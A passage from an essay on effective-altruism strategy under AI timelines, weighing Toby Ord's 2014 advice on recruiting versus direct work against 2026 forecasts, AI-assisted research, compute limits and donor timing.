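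Anthropic went public in November 2026, earlier than the median date of June 2027 in a prediction market Kaufman cited. Employees cannot sell their shares until the lock-up ends, so a small donor's money is still unusually valuable for a few more months.

Others expect a shortage of projects. *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could add about $50 billion a year to charitable spending. The post calls this estimate fairly conservative, which is hard to accept because so much of the money is promised without a timetable. But even a tenth of that sum would be five times what Coefficient expected to spend on AI and biosecurity in 2026.

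### How does Ord's advice stand in 2026?

By Ord's timetable, the decade that favoured capacity-building ended in 2024. The EA Forum's curator recently promoted his essay again, 12 years after the Global Priorities Project published it, and asked whether the movement should have spent that decade building more funding, power and general expertise. One reader answered that it still had too little talent and power for big problems, and that people had repeatedly drained resources from things that were growing well. Another wished it had invested in growth like the School for Moral Ambition, which urges people to leave well-paid jobs for useful ones. A third thought that people who expect AI very soon had too much influence on the discussion. Some people clearly regret the choices of the past decade, but their comments are not evidence that different choices would have worked better.

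In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. That is only two years earlier than 2040, the median date for human-level AI in the 2014 survey. Because 12 years have passed since that survey, the time left has roughly halved.

With a horizon of twelve years, the simple model's answer depends heavily on its assumptions. Under the original assumptions, a group should recruit for nearly nine more years. If twice as many researchers achieve only 1.23 times as much, which is Cook and Corlouer's guess for a doubling of research spending, it should recruit for less than a year. If three-quarters of recruits would have joined anyway, it should start research immediately. Better estimates of what training adds would therefore be more useful now than in 2014, when a horizon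 of 25 years or more favoured recruiting on almost any assumption.

Ord now puts more weight on uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive than on the median estimate. He gives an 80 per cent chance that it will arrive between three and 100 years from now, and about a one-in-five chance that it will arrive within five. A project that takes five years to produce results, such as a book or a new research field, therefore keeps about 80 per cent of its value. If it would otherwise be twice as good as the best quick alternative, it is still 1.6 times as good after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

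People who expect AI sooner should reach a different answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives 2030 as his median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks. On his forecast, a five-year project is more likely than not to finish too late, so even if it would be twice as good as the quick alternative, its expected value is slightly lower.

Ord also gives a reason to do direct work now, contrary to his earlier argument about nearsightedness. AI safety and governance will probably attract more people later, so an extra person makes more difference today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they consider timelines.

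In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, Ord recommended that people specialise, with some preparing for AI that arrives next year and others for AI that arrives after 2040. He accepted that work aimed at an early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but rejected the advice that everyone should choose projects that pay off within a year or two. Specialising is better than asking each person to compromise, because a five-year training programme is no use if it stops after two years. However, it requires someone to keep track of what everyone else is doing, and Ord says the full range of work is hard to know.

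### Do trained people matter less if AI can do research?

Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety in 2024 and now works at METR, expects AI to outperform the best human experts at any job they can do from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. 80,000 Hours' *It's Crunch Time* (2026) describes a critical, possibly short period when AI can greatly speed up AI research but people can still control it. Cotra argues that people should use much of this AI labour for safety and for defence against dangers such as pandemics, not just to make AI more powerful. The leading AI companies are already converging on a plan to use each generation of AI to help control the next.

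Ord anticipated part of this in 2014, when he noted that later researchers might have better tools. If an AI system will soon be able to do a year's research in a day, most of the research it could do should wait. But people will need methods for checking its work before they can trust the results, so developing those methods can't wait. Agreements about how companies will use their models in the critical period also need to come early, because a company in the middle of a race will find it much harder to spare computing power for safety.

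Whether trained people will still be valuable depends on whether the field runs short of people or computing power first. Suppose one trained person can direct and check 20 AI researchers, and the field has 1,000 such people, enough to oversee 20,000. If the field can afford computing power for only 5,000, then 750 of those people have none to oversee, so more money would help a lot and another trainee wouldn't help at all. If it can afford 50,000, people are the limit, and each new trainee adds the work of 20 AI researchers.

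Ord's experience suggests that expert supervision will matter for some time. He told Wiblin that he expects at least one blatant error in an hour's conversation with a leading model, and others that only a specialist would notice. He also thinks that a researcher who delegates a four-hour task misses the understanding she would have gained by doing it. Even a superintelligent system might need six months to 20 years to match senior people, depending on the job. But these are one philosopher's impressions, and models could improve a lot before someone who starts training today is ready to supervise them.

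The argument therefore favours experienced people over beginners. A student who starts a four-year doctorate in late 2026 will finish in 2030, perhaps just before AI can do most of what she has learnt. Programmes that take only a few months to teach a skilled professional enough to supervise AI research carry much less of this risk. AI has also improved faster at coding and mathematics than at biodefence and policy, so expertise in biodefence and policy may stay valuable for longer.

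Money is easier to use at short notice. Cook and Corlouer tested what would happen if a funder knew AGI was close and could spend more in the final months. The funder's score rose by 36 per cent if it could spend 10 per cent of its money in the last six months, and by 56 per cent if it could spend 20 per cent over the last year. They suggested treating AI assistants as a way to make this late spending more productive. But under the best plan the funder still spent faster beforehand, so the result does not support saving everything for the end.

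Donors may be unable to buy enough computing power even if they have the money, because the companies with the best models may want to keep most of their capacity for themselves. Outside researchers should therefore negotiate access before they need it. One advantage of holding shares in AI companies is that they will probably be worth most if AI becomes good at research, which is when computing power would be most useful for safety. But a lock-up can prevent donors from selling the shares in time.
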